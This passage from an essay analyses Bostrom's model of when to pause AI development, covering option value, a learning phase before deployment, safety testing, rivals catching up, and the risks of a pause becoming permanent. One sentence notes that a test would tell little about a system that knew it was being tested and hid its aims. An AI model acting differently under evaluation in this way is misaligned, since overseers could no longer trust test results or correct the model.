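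The most important objection is that the model leaves out everyone who isn't born yet. As Barnett recalls, Bostrom once calculated that, if future people count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze this perspective but left it out because of length. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

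In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote it this way despite its disclaimers. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

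Judging this kind of gamble by average life expectancy is also odd, because the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Many people would refuse both, including some who would gladly consent to a risky operation on themselves, because humanity as a whole can't consent.

### When waiting teaches the most

Someone who accepts the drawbacks Bostrom describes can still favor a pause, as long as it comes when people have the most to learn. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* raises the same objection as Belrose, that safety researchers need advanced models to study. They have plenty to study in today's models, but the systems that matter most don't exist yet.

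Bostrom elaborates on this by dividing the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody yet has a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work), and safety research makes moderate progress. In the second, developers have such a system but haven't deployed it, so researchers can experiment on it and use it to help them. He assumes that safety research then progresses very fast for weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then slows for a long time as the tractable problems run out.

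On these assumptions, the best plan usually includes a pause of months or a few years just before deployment. In many scenarios it also includes hurrying through the first phase, so that the productive pause comes sooner and fewer people die in the meantime. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The conclusion follows from a burst of progress that he assumes and that no one has yet observed.

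Another version of the model comes closest to a calculation of option value. The developer doesn't know the finished system's chance of causing a catastrophe, and starts by treating seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely. Each time safety work lowers that chance by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current chance of causing a catastrophe. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which does better than any fixed delay.

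These tests are quite informative. The seven values average 50%, and a single pass would lower the average to about 20% if we ignore the safety work done before the test. The test would be much less useful against a system that knew it was being tested and hid its aims. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Options that a pause uses up

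Pausing later is possible only if someone can still stop AI development then. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, a commenter called it foolhardy not to build a "stop button", which he thought people couldn't build later. Inspectors, chip registers and a law that lets officials halt a training run would preserve the option of pausing without requiring a pause now, but a government could misuse these powers.

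Pausing early might also make a later pause harder. A leading company or country can spend its lead on precautions just before deployment, but only if it still has a lead. Suppose that in the invented example a rival builds its own system during the wait with probability *s*, and that the consequences fall on everyone. If the rival has a 20% chance of causing the loss instead of 10%, its system has an expected value of −4, and waiting with full learning is worth

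18(1 − *s*) − 4*s* − 2,

which is below 8 once *s* is above about 0.36. If the rival is just as careful as the managers, waiting remains better until *s* reaches 0.8.

Either pausing or continuing can eliminate a chance of international agreement. A country that pauses alone gives up a concession it could have traded for a rival's restraint, though Lifland expects stopping first to make the offer more believable. If nobody pauses, more developers may reach dangerous capabilities, and a treaty would then need more signatories.

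Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several describe a pause that fails to stop anything, because work moves elsewhere, signatories cheat or regulators produce paperwork instead of safety. Those are reasons to design it well. Others would be hard to reverse even if everyone later agreed that the pause had been a mistake:

- An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it.
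- The machinery that enforces a pause could move the world towards totalitarian rule.
- Campaigning could make some people violent and the subject so divisive that legislators can no longer pass careful laws.
- A recession could leave people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over what they have.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. The list shows only that an act can be easy to stop and still have lasting effects, so developers' ability to resume work doesn't prove that a pause is reversible.

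Bostrom also compares three kinds of pause. A pause in which a front-runner uses up its lead ends when competitors catch up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. A government moratorium can last longer and might continue after it is no longer needed, especially if it grew out of a mass movement against AI. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. In terms of the example, a pause by one company has a low *q* and a high *s*, and a worldwide one has the reverse. Short joint suspensions, with inspectors checking that the largest computing centers are idle, might keep both fairly low. Bostrom thinks the United States and China could agree to one if their AI programs were about equally advanced.

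### Whether someone deeply ignorant can use this argument

DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness applies to halting as much as to anything else, even though waiting to learn more may sound like an option open to a completely clueless person. The value of waiting depends on forecasts of the kind he distrusts, namely that the pause will end, that researchers will learn something relevant, and that whoever is in charge by then will use the knowledge well. The invented example obscures the need for the last forecast because the same managers decide before and after the wait. In reality, a rival, a new government or a board with different aims might make the later decision.

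Suppose a manager grants that the pause would bring full learning, but can only say that *q* is between 10% and 60%. The value of waiting then ranges from 14.2 down to 5.2, while building now is worth 8. Under a rule such as maximality, the manager may do either. Extinction is permanent and most pauses aren't, but a deeply ignorant manager has no grounds for leaving a small chance of permanent harm from pausing out of the calculation.

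Six months of tests during a pause might show whether a model obeys its makers, but they wouldn't show whether a future controlled by humans is better than the alternatives for everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni's doubts were largely about the second question. He allows that far more evidence might resolve these doubts, which gives a clueless person some reason to hope that humanity survives long enough to find out. But this hope is a reason to pause only if they also believe that a pause makes survival more likely, which was the original question.

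The argument that a pause keeps options open is more useful to managers who care mainly about the next few decades. They need to judge whether rivals will stop, what a particular test could detect, and when their own training run would restart, and they can check some of those judgments within months.
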